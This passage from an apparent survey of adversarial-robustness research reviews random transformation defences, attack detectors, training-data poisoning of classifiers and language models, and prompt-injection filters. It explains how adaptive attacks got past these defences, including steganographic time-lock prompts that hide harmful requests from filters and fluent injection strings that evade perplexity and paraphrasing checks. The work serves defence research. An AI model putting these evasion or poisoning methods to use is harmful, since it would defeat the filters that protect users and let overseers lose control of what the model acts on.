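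Gao and colleagues found the same thing in a simpler case, where each photograph was rotated by a random angle between -90 and 90 degrees. The attacker could compute 50 gradients and change the image by up to 8 brightness levels. The attack succeeded on 100% of 1,000 photographs, whether it took ten steps with five random rotations each or 50 steps with one rotation each. When the attacker had to produce a particular wrong label, both versions succeeded 99% of the time. An ordinary attack uses a new random rotation at every step, so its small steps together already roughly average over the rotations.

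Averaging starts to help the attack when the randomness is strong. Gao and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of half the full brightness range and again required the attack to produce a particular wrong label. Using 1,000 gradients, the attack succeeded 34.8% of the time without averaging and 40.3% when it averaged over ten draws per step.

### BaRT

The early defences may not have been random enough. *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense* (Raff, Sylvester and colleagues, 2019) had already introduced a much more random one, BaRT. For each input, BaRT picks several transformations from a pool of 25 and applies them in random order with random settings. The pool includes swirling the image, lowering its colour precision, cropping it and stretching its contrast. BaRT's designers argued that combining these individually weak transformations produced a strong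 defence. They reported 36% accuracy under attack, compared with 1.5% for adversarial training, according to *Demystify Random Transform Defenses* (Sitawarin, 2022).

Their adaptive test used EOT to handle the randomness and BPDA to handle the transformations without usable gradients, with a small neural network trained to imitate each transformation. They also found that, with ten transformations in use, each of the attacker's steps was almost at right angles to the one before, and took this as evidence that no single perturbation could work against so many combinations.

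BaRT went unbroken for about three years. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) rebuilt it because the original code and weights were not public. They tested it on photographs of ten kinds of object with an attack budget of 16 levels, and compared three ways of getting gradients. The table shows the accuracy that remained.

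| Gradients used in the attack | Nearly all of BaRT's transformations | Only those with exact gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Networks that imitate the transformations | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Slope of 1 for every transformation | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact gradients wherever they exist | 25.2% | 26.1% |

The elaborate imitations did worse than pretending that the transformations did nothing. Sitawarin and colleagues suggest several reasons. Each output pixel in an imitating network depended only on input pixels within about 11 positions, whereas cropping can move a pixel much further across a 224-pixel image. The networks had also learned from untouched images, but during an attack they received images that other transformations had already altered. Finally, because the gradient passes through several transformations, one bad imitation can ruin it. Steps at right angles to one another could therefore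 indicate bad gradients as well as a strong defence.

Sitawarin and colleagues then restricted the pool to transformations with exact gradients and searched automatically for the settings that gave the most robustness. With these settings, the defense was 89% accurate without an attack and 71% accurate under standard EOT.

But EOT's gradients vary from draw to draw, and this variation slows the search. In the simplest theory, for a smooth problem with a single peak, the error left after T steps is of the order of

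1/T + σ/√T

where σ measures how much the gradients vary. So Sitawarin and colleagues designed an attack with steadier gradients. Standard EOT computes an error for each draw and averages the errors. Their attack averages the classifier's raw scores first, and then measures how far the best wrong label is ahead of the correct one. It gives more weight to the parts of the gradient that pass through the network's shortcut connections, and it carries momentum from earlier steps at several different rates. Accuracy fell to 6%. With the momentum but not the other changes it fell only to 23%, and with the other changes but not the momentum, to 51%.

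Adversarial training kept 37% accuracy on the same photographs. On a standard set of smaller photographs, with an attack budget of 8 levels, the random defence did better and kept 30%, compared with 45% for adversarial training and 0% for an ordinary model. That 30% may partly reflect real robustness, but the 71% also seemed to until someone found a better way to search for attacks.

### Robustness and invariance

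More randomness also makes the classifier less accurate on ordinary inputs. Designers usually respond by retraining it on transformed images until it gives the same answer whatever the draw. Gao and colleagues call a classifier F *invariant* to a set of transformations if

F(t(x)) = F(x) for every transformation t and every input x

If this holds completely, the transformation never changes the classifier's prediction, so any image that fools the undefended classifier also fools the defended one.

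To study the stages before that point, they use a model in which each input x is a single number. Half the inputs belong to class −1 and half to class +1, and each class follows a bell curve of variance 1 around its label. The undefended classifier predicts +1 if x is positive. The defence adds a random number θ with mean 1 and variance 1, which shifts the inputs and scatters them. Retraining moves the classifier's threshold from 0 to 1 to compensate for the shift. The defender then takes a majority vote over many draws of θ, which cancels the scatter.

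The attacker may move x by up to ε in either direction. Gao and colleagues measure robustness as the share of correctly classified inputs that stay correct under attack. With Φ(z) as the chance that a standard bell-curve variable is below z, this share is

- Φ(1 − ε) / Φ(1) with no defence,
- [Φ(−ε/√2) + Φ((2 − ε)/√2)] / [Φ(0) + Φ(2/√2)] with the random shift,
- Φ((1 − ε)/√2) / Φ(1/√2) after retraining,

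and majority voting returns it to the first formula. The √2 appears because the variances of the input and the noise add up to 2. For a budget of ε = 0.5, the results are as follows.

| Classifier | Correct without attack | Correct inputs that survive attack | All inputs correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.841 | 0.822 | 0.691 |
| Random shift | 0.711 | 0.857 | 0.609 |
| Random shift, retrained | 0.760 | 0.839 | 0.638 |
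| Retrained, with majority vote | 0.841 | 0.822 | 0.691 |

By Gao and colleagues' measure, the random shift helps, and each step that restores accuracy removes some of the benefit. The last column shows the opposite trend. Out of 1,000 inputs, the undefended classifier gets 841 right, and the attacker then causes errors on 150 of them. With the random shift, the classifier gets only 711 right before the attack, and the attacker causes errors on 102 of those. The survival rate rises because 102 of 711 is a smaller share than 150 of 841, but about 80 more inputs end up with the wrong answer.

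The survival rate leaves out inputs that the defence gets wrong without an attack, so a defence can score higher by making more of these errors. The share of all inputs classified correctly under attack doesn't have this flaw. By this measure, the random shift does harm when the attacker's budget is below 1, and retraining and voting only undo that harm. Above 1 the shift helps. With a budget of 2, the share is 0.289 with the random shift and 0.159 with no defence. Gao and colleagues also attribute the apparent robustness of these defences to the errors the defences introduce.

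A theorem in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* generalises the pattern. It defines the rate of invariance as the probability that the defended classifier gives the same answer as the undefended one. As the defender raises this rate, by moving the threshold towards 1 and then voting, the survival rate strictly falls. According to the appendix, the theorem assumes that the defence only adds a random number, with mean 1 and variance 1, to the input, and that the attacker's budget is 1. It also assumes that the defender gains invariance only by moving the threshold, and afterwards takes a large number of votes.

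With a budget of 1, the model classifies exactly half of all inputs correctly under attack, wherever the threshold lies and whether or not the defender uses voting. The survival rate is therefore 0.5 divided by the ordinary accuracy, and it falls in the theorem only because the accuracy rises. The theorem is correct, but it doesn't show that retraining makes any more inputs vulnerable.

Not every random defence is equivalent to having none. In one dimension, with symmetric noise, voting over noisy copies of the input restores the original threshold. But a neural network's boundary between two labels is far more irregular, and voting can smooth it out. Randomised smoothing, which comes with a guarantee, relies on this.

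Gao and colleagues' experiments follow the same pattern as their model. With up to six of BaRT's transformations, retraining raised accuracy above 90%, and the attack's success rate rose to nearly 100%. The appendix gives figures for attacks that aim for one particular wrong label on small photographs with added noise.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Accuracy before retraining | Accuracy after | Attack success before retraining | Attack success after |
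|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 23.4% | 83.6% | 52.1% | 63.1% |
| 0.25 | 14.7% | 77.9% | 1.1% | 29.5% |
| 0.50 | 12.3% | 71.1% | 0.0% | 18.1% |
| 1.00 | 10.1% | 56.7% | 0.0% | 12.3% |

The attack failed completely only against classifiers that were little more accurate than guessing, which would be right 10% of the time with ten labels. But not all the retrained models were as vulnerable as undefended ones. The attack succeeded less often against models retrained to handle more noise, though accuracy fell from 84% to 57% as the noise increased.

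### Attackers with few queries, and attackers with many

The case for random transformations is strongest when the attacker can only send inputs and observe the results. The attacker needs a new query for every random draw, and a single misleading answer can send the search in the wrong direction, as it did for the people who faced a noisy spam filter. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues accept in *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?* that random defences make attacks harder in this setting, at least when the attacker can make few queries.

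*Random Logit Scaling* (2026) measured how often such an attacker succeeds by averaging. The attacker ran for up to 1,000 steps and repeated each query up to ten times, so an attack could take 10,000 queries. It succeeded almost 80% of the time against one earlier random defence and about 70% against two others. The paper's proposed method randomises the classifier's output scores instead of its input, and reportedly reduced the attacker's success by at least around 45%. Any of these defences could work better than the test suggests for a service that limits each account to a few hundred queries.

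Randomness helps an attacker who can resubmit the same image until one attempt succeeds, whereas a fixed defence returns the same result every time. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, therefore recommend removing the randomness where possible. They made fixed versions of three random defences by using the same noise for every input, and two were about as robust as the originals. The third, the diffusion purifier DiffPure, kept 67% accuracy with one noise pattern and 88% with random noise, but alternating between three patterns removed the difference.

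*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) turns this kind of comparison into a formula:

measured robustness = robustness with the draw fixed + a remainder due to randomness

The paper regards only the first part as genuine and attributes the remainder to the difficulty of finding attacks. That may be too strict, since a real attacker doesn't know the random draw either. If no perturbation within the attacker's budget works for most draws, the remainder protects the system. But if such perturbations exist and the attacker's search is too noisy to find them, the protection lasts until someone improves the search, as Sitawarin and colleagues did.

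It is often hard to tell which of these applies. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) used a strong white-box attack on defences for language models and drove most of the deterministic ones to nearly 0% robustness. Defences that randomly masked or replaced parts of the text still scored over 60%, but the paper argues that their true robustness is probably quite low and that the randomness hides successful attacks from the search.

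Some new random defences still rest on the argument that Gao and colleagues tested. *MOAT* (2026) uses random resizing and rounding to protect image models against inputs designed to waste their computing time. It argues that an adaptive attacker would need EOT, which would make the attack much slower, and it keeps the randomness moderate to preserve accuracy. But attackers have not needed EOT against random resizing in the past, and ordinary attacks have worked best against moderate randomness.

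*DRIFT* (2025) offers stronger evidence for a newer transformation defence, which it tested with both BPDA and EOT. On two of its four image models, the defence kept over 50% accuracy, while BaRT and JPEG compression fell below 10%. One of the two attacks used was AutoAttack, a standard package. In Sitawarin and colleagues' tests, AutoAttack with averaging left their random defence at 85% accuracy, while a better attack left it at 6%, partly because AutoAttack stops once it has fooled the classifier a single time. The *DRIFT* defence therefore still needs testing with an attack designed to produce steady gradients.

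Gao and colleagues would prefer to choose at random between different features of the input, each sufficient for classification. For example, a system that listens for a spoken keyword might recognise it from any of several frequency bands. If the system picked a band at random, and an attack on one band didn't carry over to the others, the attacker would have to spread a limited perturbation across all of them. The system could then be accurate on every band without becoming easier to attack, which random resizing and rotation don't allow.

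## Filters that reject suspicious inputs

After a fixed or random transformation, a classifier still has to label the attacked image correctly. A filter's job seems easier because it only has to tell attacks from ordinary inputs, and the system can refuse to answer when the filter detects an attack.

### Scores, thresholds and rare attacks

A filter computes a suspicion score for each input and rejects the input if the score is above a threshold. The score might be the perplexity of a text, the distance between an image and typical images, or the output of a network trained on examples of attacks. With nearly every filter, some harmless inputs score higher than some attacks, so no threshold separates the two perfectly. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also rejects more harmless inputs.

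How much this matters depends on how rare attacks are. If a share π of all inputs are attacks, then

harmless inputs rejected per attack caught = [(1 − π) × false positive rate] / [π × detection rate]

Suppose one input in 100,000 is an attack, and a filter catches 95% of attacks and rejects 0.5% of harmless inputs. Out of 100,000 inputs, it rejects about 500 harmless ones and has a 95% chance of catching the single attack, which works out to about 526 harmless inputs rejected for each attack caught. An employee who reviewed the rejected inputs would find that nearly all were false alarms. If one input in ten were an attack, the same filter would reject about one harmless input for every 21 attacks it caught.

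The next table shows the effect of moving this filter's threshold, assuming that the scores for attacks and for harmless inputs follow bell curves of equal width.

| False positive rate | Attacks caught | Harmless inputs rejected per attack caught |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98.5% | about 2,030 |
| 0.5% | 95% | 526 |
| 0.1% | 87% | 115 |
| 0.01% | 69% | 14 |

The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Lowering the share of harmless inputs rejected from 0.5% to 0.1% spares 400 in every 100,000, but the filter then misses another 8% of attacks. The change is worthwhile unless one missed attack does as much harm as about 5,000 wrongful rejections. For spam, Graham considered wrongful rejections the worse error, but for a request that could help someone build a weapon, a miss would do far more harm than a wrongful rejection.

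The table also assumes that attackers don't adapt their inputs to lower the score.

### Ten detectors in 2017

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten methods of detecting adversarial examples, taken from the first seven papers on the subject. They used handwritten digits and small colour photographs, and considered three attackers. One didn't know there was a detector, one knew everything about it, and one knew how the defender had trained it but didn't have the trained detector.

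Several detectors did badly even against an attacker who didn't know about them. One, a network that took the outputs of the classifier's inner layers as input, caught 99% of simple attacks on photographs. But against a stronger attack, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and wrongly rejected 28% of ordinary photographs.

Another detector split each image into components and flagged images that made unusual use of the components that matter least in ordinary images. It worked on digits, but Carlini and Wagner traced its success to the border pixels. These are almost always exactly black because the digits sit in the middle of the frame, and standard attacks had brightened them slightly. An attacker can avoid this by leaving the border unchanged. On colour photographs, normal and attacked images showed no difference in their use of these components.

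The attacker with full knowledge got past all ten detectors. Against those in the table, he succeeded almost every time, and the detector only forced him to make a larger change to the image. The size of a change here is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

| Detector | Images | Attacks caught if the attacker ignores it | Average change needed without it | Average change needed to evade it |
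|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra label for attacks, added to the classifier | Digits | 98.5% | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate network trained on attack images | Digits | 98% | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Network reading the classifier's inner layers | Photographs | 81% | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Dropout | Digits | 75% | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Dropout | Photographs | 95% | about 0.2 | 1.1 |

The dropout detector runs the classifier about 30 times, each time with different random parts of the network switched off, and rejects images on which the answers vary. Carlini and Wagner considered it the only one of the ten detectors they had not completely broken. Attackers had to make changes about five times larger to evade it on photographs, but the changes were still invisible to people.

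Keeping the trained detector secret helped little, because an attacker could train a substitute on different data and craft images to fool the substitute. Against the detector with an extra label, 98% of these images also fooled the real system, with changes only 4% larger than those needed to fool an undefended classifier.

Carlini and Wagner recommend that designers report how many attacks a detector catches at a false positive rate of 1%, since a detector can have high accuracy and still raise many false alarms. Even a 1% rate is high for a busy service. If one input in 100,000 is an attack, a detector that catches every attack at that rate still rejects about 1,000 harmless inputs for each attack it catches.

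### Why one input can get past both

It may seem that an image altered enough to fool the classifier must look suspicious to the detector. Carlini and Wagner's attack shows why this is wrong. They merged the two into a single classifier with one more label, "attack". If Zᵢ(x) is the classifier's score for label i, and D(x) is positive when the detector rejects x, the new label's score is

(D(x) + 1) × the largest Zᵢ(x)

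Suppose the classifier gives "cat" a score of 4 and "dog" a score of 6. If D is 0.5, "attack" scores 9 and wins. If D is −0.5, "attack" scores 3 and "dog" wins. An attacker who wants the system to accept a cat as a dog therefore needs to make "dog" win in the merged classifier, and he can use the same gradient attack as before.

A little geometry suggests why the extra condition costs him so little. Let w be the direction in pixel space that raises the wrong label's lead fastest, and v the direction that raises the suspicion score fastest. Without a detector, the attacker moves the image along w. With one, he first removes the part of w that points along v:

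δ = w − [(w·v) / (v·v)] v

A small change along δ raises the wrong label's lead without changing the suspicion score. To raise the lead by the same amount as before, the attacker needs a change 1/sin θ times as large, where θ is the angle between w and v. This factor is 1.15 at 60 degrees and 2 at 30 degrees. The detector becomes a serious obstacle only when the two directions almost coincide, and in an image with thousands of pixel values they can differ in many ways. Real networks are nonlinear, so this is a rough guide, but it fits the increases of 10% to 34% in the first three rows of the table.

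An adaptive attack can make a detector look stronger than it is if the attacker sets up the search badly. When Carlini and Wagner merged the dropout detector with the classifier in this way, the detector still caught 60% of their images, because its score varied too much for the search to follow. They then picked several random versions of the network, kept them fixed, and searched for an image that all of them mislabelled in the same way, which worked 98% of the time.

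### Feature squeezing and other combinations

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested whether weak detectors become strong when combined, using three combinations, the best known of which is feature squeezing.

Feature squeezing turns two of the transformations described earlier into a filter. The system classifies the original image, a copy with fewer levels of colour, and a copy smoothed with a median filter, which gives three lists of label probabilities. Squeezing should barely affect an ordinary image but disrupt an attack, so the system adds up the differences between each pair of lists and rejects the image if the largest total exceeds a threshold, which was 0.3076 for digits. If the original is "cat" with probability 0.95 and "dog" with 0.05, and the smoothed copy is "cat" with 0.60 and "dog" with 0.40, the total is 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.70, so the system rejects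 the image.

The designers chose the two kinds of squeezing to complement each other. Reducing the colours removes small changes to many pixels, and smoothing removes large changes to a few. The filter was right 99.74% of the time on a test set made up half of attacks and half of ordinary digits, but those attacks were not designed to evade it.

Warren He and colleagues looked for images that the classifier mislabelled in the same way with and without squeezing. They followed the classifier's gradients on the original image and on the smoothed copy. Reducing the colours leaves no gradient to follow, so they checked the colour-reduced copy during the search and restarted from several random points. They succeeded for every image they tried. On digits, the attack changed the images by 4.76 on average, compared with 3.86 against colour reduction alone and 1.38 against no defence. On photographs,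 the attack images had an average suspicion score of 0.168, which was lower than the average of 0.225 for unaltered photographs.

They also combined three detectors that Carlini and Wagner had already broken, and rejected an image if any of the three flagged it. If each detector missed 10% of attacks independently, all three would miss only 0.1%. (Three detectors that each wrongly rejected 1% of harmless images could together reject nearly 3%.) But the combination raised the average change needed to attack a photograph only from 0.11 to 0.18, which is still invisible.

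The detectors tended to miss the same images. Images made to evade only the separate network from the earlier table also evaded the inner-layer detector 43% of the time. They evaded the third detector, which measures how typical an image looks in the classifier's last hidden layer, 96% of the time. That detector added almost nothing on photographs, where Carlini and Wagner had found that it rated 80% of attack images as more typical than the originals. An attacker can also target all three detectors at once by treating the highest of their suspicion scores as the score of a single detector and searching for images that keep it low.

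### Filtering the training data

Filters can also screen training examples. In data poisoning, an attacker adds examples to the training data so that the trained model fails in a way that suits him. A developer who discovers the poisoning can remove the suspicious examples and retrain the model. This goes further than the other repairs because it changes the model's weights, but the developer alters only the data, not the training method.

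The usual way of finding poison is to look for outliers. Poisoned examples that resemble clean ones should have little effect on the model, the reasoning goes, so effective poison ought to look unusual. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, studied five filters of this kind. The simplest computes the average μ of all the examples with a given label and scores each example x by its distance from that average:

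s(x) = ‖x − μ‖

The developer then discards the 5% of each class with the highest scores. Another filter measures distance only along the line that joins the two class averages. Of the other three, one scores an example by how badly a model trained on all the data fits it, one by how far it lies outside the data's main patterns of variation, and one by its distance to its fifth-nearest neighbour.

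The attacker could add poison equal to 3% of the clean data, so a filter that discards 5% could have removed all of it. The filters worked against the older attacks that Koh and colleagues tried, which were designed without a filter in mind.

Koh and colleagues designed their attacks to evade such filters by exploiting the fact that each filter estimates what is normal from data that already includes the poison. If the attacker puts many poisoned examples in nearly the same place, each has close neighbours, and the nearest-neighbour filter passes them all. They proved that clustering doesn't weaken the attack on common two-class linear models, because poisoned examples at just two distinct points, one per class, can do whatever a more scattered attack can.

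A small cluster can't move a class average very far, so for the filters based on averages the attacker searches only among points that are close enough to pass. For the filter that checks how well a model fits each example, he works backwards:

1. He chooses a bad classifier that he would like the developer to end up with.
2. He looks for poison that pushes training towards that classifier and that the classifier fits well.
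3. The developer trains on everything, gets something close to the bad classifier, and uses it to look for examples that fit badly. The poison fits, so it stays in.

Poisoned training data raised a spam filter's error on the Enron emails from 3% to 24%, whichever of the five defenses the developer used to screen out suspicious data. The attacker added about 124 poisoned emails, equal to 3% of the 4,137 clean emails in the training set. On film reviews, the error in telling positive reviews from negative ones rose from 12% to 29%.

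The filters worked better in other tests. On the task of telling a handwritten 1 from a 7, where the classes are far apart, one of the new attacks had almost no effect. Earlier work had proved that no attack of that size could do much harm on this task against the two filters based on averages. On the Enron emails, the filter based on fit greatly reduced the damage when the attacker guessed the developer's training method wrong. Koh and colleagues also gave the attacker a lot of information, including the clean training data and the test data. Their poisoned emails were only lists of word counts, which a person might have recognised as nonsense.

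### Poison in the training data of language models

Language models are trained on far more text than anyone can read, and poisoned documents can be a tiny share of it. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that the number of poisoned documents needed for an attack hardly depended on the size of the dataset (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025).

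The base-rate problem is extreme when filtering training data, because poison can be a tiny share of the text. *AI Integrity* (2026) gives the example of a model trained on 100 trillion tokens with a filter that removes 99.9% of poison. An attacker would need to plant 287 million poisoned tokens for enough to get through, which is only 0.00029% of the training text. If the filter also had a false positive rate of 1%, it would discard a trillion clean tokens.

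Looking for badly fitting examples seems to work no better on language models. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) poisoned 1% of 10,000 training examples to make a model refuse certain requests. Discarding the half of the data that the model fitted worst removed 48% of the poisoned examples, about as much as discarding a random half would have removed. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 harmless ones and tried to find them with three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge. Most configurations detected none of the poisoned examples, which read like ordinary training examples on the subject.

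In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested filters that had information no real defender would have. They told a language model to love a particular target, such as the United Kingdom, and to give short answers to everyday requests. They then deleted every answer that mentioned the target or seemed to favour it. Other models trained on the remaining answers still picked up the preference.

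One filter was a language model given a full description of the attack, including the target. It removed answers that sounded British, such as a list of party supplies that included "bin liners", but flagged at most 5.8% of the data for any of the four targets. A filter based on word frequencies flagged at most 5.4%. These rates are close to the false positive rates of similar filters on clean data. But the same kinds of filter caught every example of an older attack that relied on a strange code word.

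GPT-4.1 named the UK in 50% of its answers to questions about its favourites after training on the pro-UK data with a random tenth removed. The figure was 56% when the fully informed filter was used instead, and 44% when another model had paraphrased every answer in the data. A classifier trained on samples of the actual poison stopped the attack for only one target in four. Draganov and colleagues suspect that the preference is transmitted through subtle patterns of wording that models associate with the target, but they haven't identified these patterns.

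An attacker would need extensive access to use this method. In the main tests, every answer in the dataset was poisoned, and the effect depended on the poisoned share of the data rather than the number of poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for their attacks. A company that checks where its datasets come from may therefore be able to prevent an attack that it could not filter out.

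Some newer filters are at least better tested. *TraceGuard* (2026) presents a filter for training data that combines several media, such as text and images. It tests the filter against adaptive attacks, reports the weaknesses that remain, and measures how much legitimate data the filter discards, including when none of the data is poisoned.

### A robust detector implies a robust classifier

Many detectors have failed, which raises doubt that detecting attacks is much easier than classifying them correctly. Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that, if computing time doesn't matter, a detector that withstands attacks of a given size can be turned into a classifier that withstands attacks half that size.

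Call a detector robust on an image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every altered image within ε of x, either rejects the image or still gives the correct label. Tramèr uses such a detector to build a classifier that never rejects anything. Given an image x̂, which an attacker may have altered by up to ε/2, the classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it returns a label, use that label.
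2. If it rejects x̂, search all the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and use the label of that image.

The search always succeeds, because the detector accepts the original x, which is within ε/2 of x̂. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x. The detector either rejects or correctly labels every image in that range, and it accepted this one, so the label is correct. A detector robust to changes of 8 brightness levels therefore gives a classifier robust to changes of 4. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

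Tramèr used the theorem to check the claims made for 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. One detector for small photographs reportedly kept 75% accuracy against changes of size 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% accuracy against changes of size 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%. None of the papers reported such a breakthrough, and most of the detectors had been tested only on fixed attacks.

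The theorem doesn't prove those claims false. The classifier it constructs has to search too many images for anyone to run it, so a fast detector might exist even if no fast classifier does. Tramèr replies that a shortage of training data, not of computing time, seems to hold back robust classifiers. If so, even a robust classifier too slow to run would be a surprise. This is a judgement about the state of the field, and new methods could overturn it.

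The proof also requires a distance measure that satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Such a measure exists for small changes to pixels, but the usual measure for a sticker placed on a picture does not satisfy the inequality, and a harmful prompt may have no original to measure from. The theorem also does not cover filters that catch most of the attacks people actually send but miss some that they could send.

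Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a slow detector robust at ε. The best classifier he cites for small photographs had 79% accuracy against changes of 4 levels, so the corresponding detector would have the same accuracy against changes of 8 levels. But it could reject or mislabel up to 21% of unaltered photographs, which is far too many for a service that is rarely attacked.

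### Prompts that no fast filter can recognise

For language models, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved a limit of a different kind. They showed that there are language models for which no efficient prompt filter can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. Their main theorem rests on four premises:

- The filter runs much faster than the language model.
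- The filter can't use the model's weights or internal calculations.
- Innocent prompts are varied enough to hide a message in.
- Time-lock puzzles exist.

A time-lock puzzle is quick to make but slow to solve. In a standard version, the solver must find the remainder when r, squared t times in a row, is divided by n, the product of two secret prime numbers. If r = 2, t = 10 and n = 77, a solver who doesn't know the primes has to square ten times, keeping only the remainder on division by 77 each time, and gets 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. The puzzle's maker knows that 77 = 7 × 11, so she can compute (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, find that 2¹⁰ leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, and get 2⁴ = 16 directly. With large primes, she can choose a t big enough to keep the solver busy for as long as she wants, and her own calculation still takes only a moment.

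The attacker uses the puzzle to hide a harmful request:

1. He makes a puzzle and encrypts the request with the solution as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like a string of random bits.
2. He runs a program that writes innocent prompts, but lets these bits make its random choices. If the program is equally likely to write "sunny" or "rainy", a 0 might produce "sunny" and a 1 "rainy". The result reads like any other innocent prompt.
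3. The language model recovers the bits from the choice of words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.

A filter without time to solve the puzzle can't distinguish this prompt from an innocent one. If it could, it could also distinguish the puzzle and the encrypted request from random bits, which the cryptography rules out. If the attacker and the model share a secret key, the attack works without a puzzle, even against a filter that runs longer than the model. Ball and colleagues also prove related limits for filters that rewrite prompts and filters that check the model's answers.

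The theorem shows only that such language models exist. The model in the proof contains a procedure for decoding hidden requests, and the theorem doesn't imply that filters will fail for models without one. Ball and colleagues accept that this procedure may be contrived, but reply that attacks which looked artificial on paper have later caused real losses, such as the 2016 theft of more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum contracts. A weaker version of the problem already exists, since a capable model may be able to interpret a cipher or a rare language that a small filter cannot.

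The theorem's premises suggest two possible ways around it. A filter with as much computing time as the model could solve the puzzle, although Ball and colleagues ask why anyone with such a capable and trusted filter would still need the untrusted model. A company may have trained both itself and have no reason to think the model hides a decoder, in which case the main objection is the expense of running the filter. The theorem also doesn't cover a filter that reads the model's internal calculations as it processes the prompt, because the model must decode the hidden request before acting on it.

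## Filters and rewriting for language models

Attackers have got past the filters that developers put in front of language models without needing time-lock puzzles. Developers use many of these filters, along with rewriting steps, to stop prompt injection. When an assistant summarises someone's email, it receives one long text containing the developer's instructions, the user's request and whatever strangers wrote in the emails. Current models don't perfectly distinguish instructions from material they should only read, as Shi, Lin and colleagues explain in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). But the developer knows which parts came from outside, so she can check, reword or label them. She has no such advantage against a jailbreak, where the user writes the attack himself.

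### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter rejects text that a language model finds improbable. For a passage of n tokens x₁ to xₙ,

perplexity = exp[−(1/n) · Σₜ ln P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)]

where P is the probability that the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, cite an earlier measurement in which nearly 90% of the jumbled strings that GCG produces had a perplexity above 1,000.

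A long email can hide a short string, because perplexity is averaged over the whole text. Suppose an email has 180 tokens of ordinary prose with a perplexity of 20, followed by 20 tokens of gibberish with a perplexity of 5,000. The whole email has a perplexity of only about 35. A filter can avoid this by scoring short windows of text and using the highest score. Shi and colleagues got the best results with windows of 20 tokens. But code, web addresses and formulas are also improbable, so a strict filter rejects harmless emails that contain them.

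A perplexity filter works only against attacks that look like gibberish. In early tests on Gemini 1.5, Shi and colleagues set the filter to reject 1% of harmless emails. It caught 69% to 75% of the attacks that ended in random tokens, and none of those written in ordinary language. Pratap and colleagues collected 100 jailbreaks, mainly from public sources, many of them role-play or fictional scenarios, and tried them on six open models. Their perplexity check flagged none of them at any of five thresholds. The jailbreaks were no more improbable than harmless prompts, so moving the threshold would not have helped.

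An attacker who uses automated search can also make his strings more fluent. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, tested this on agents that could take actions such as making a payment, built on two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B. The attacker had white-box access to the agent and the defence. When he ignored the perplexity filter, it flagged 65% of his strings, and his attacks succeeded 24% of the time on Vicuna and 22% on Llama. When he also optimised for fluency, the filter flagged 1%, and his success rates rose to 76% and 61%.

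### Paraphrasing

Paraphrasing the untrusted text with a second language model usually destroys a string that depends on exact tokens, but it keeps a request written in plain language. Shi and colleagues mention that the paraphraser may also detect an attack and refuse to reword it, so the attack never reaches the main model.

Paraphrasing must finish before the main model can start, whereas a filter can run at the same time. Paraphrasing may also lose details from complicated text, although Shi and colleagues saw no drop in quality when Gemini summarised paraphrased emails.

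Pratap and colleagues tested a defence that rewords each prompt seven times, runs the model on every version and takes a majority vote. On their collection of jailbreaks, the average attack success rate was 16.0% with the defence and 13.3% without it. The difference could easily be due to chance, but there was no sign that rewording helped. The choice of model mattered far more. Without the defence, four of the six models refused all 100 prompts, while one complied with 24 and another with 56. The defence failed even though these were static attacks, with no prompts designed to survive rewording.

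Attackers can make token strings survive paraphrasing too, by including the paraphraser in their search for the strings. When Zhan and colleagues did this, their success rate against paraphrasing rose from 53% to 79% on Vicuna and from 8% to 54% on Llama.

### Marking, repetition and warnings

Other repairs keep the wording of the untrusted text but try to change how the model treats it. *Marking*, also known as spotlighting, shows the model which text to distrust. The simplest version puts delimiters around the retrieved text. Shi and colleagues inserted a special token after every eight characters of the untrusted text and told the model not to trust instructions in the marked text. This roughly doubles the number of tokens in that text.

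Their experiments suggest that marking worked mainly by breaking words into unusual pieces. This made the model less likely to follow instructions in the text, but it could still summarise the text. They therefore expect marking to work poorly on Chinese and Japanese, where a single character can carry a word's meaning.

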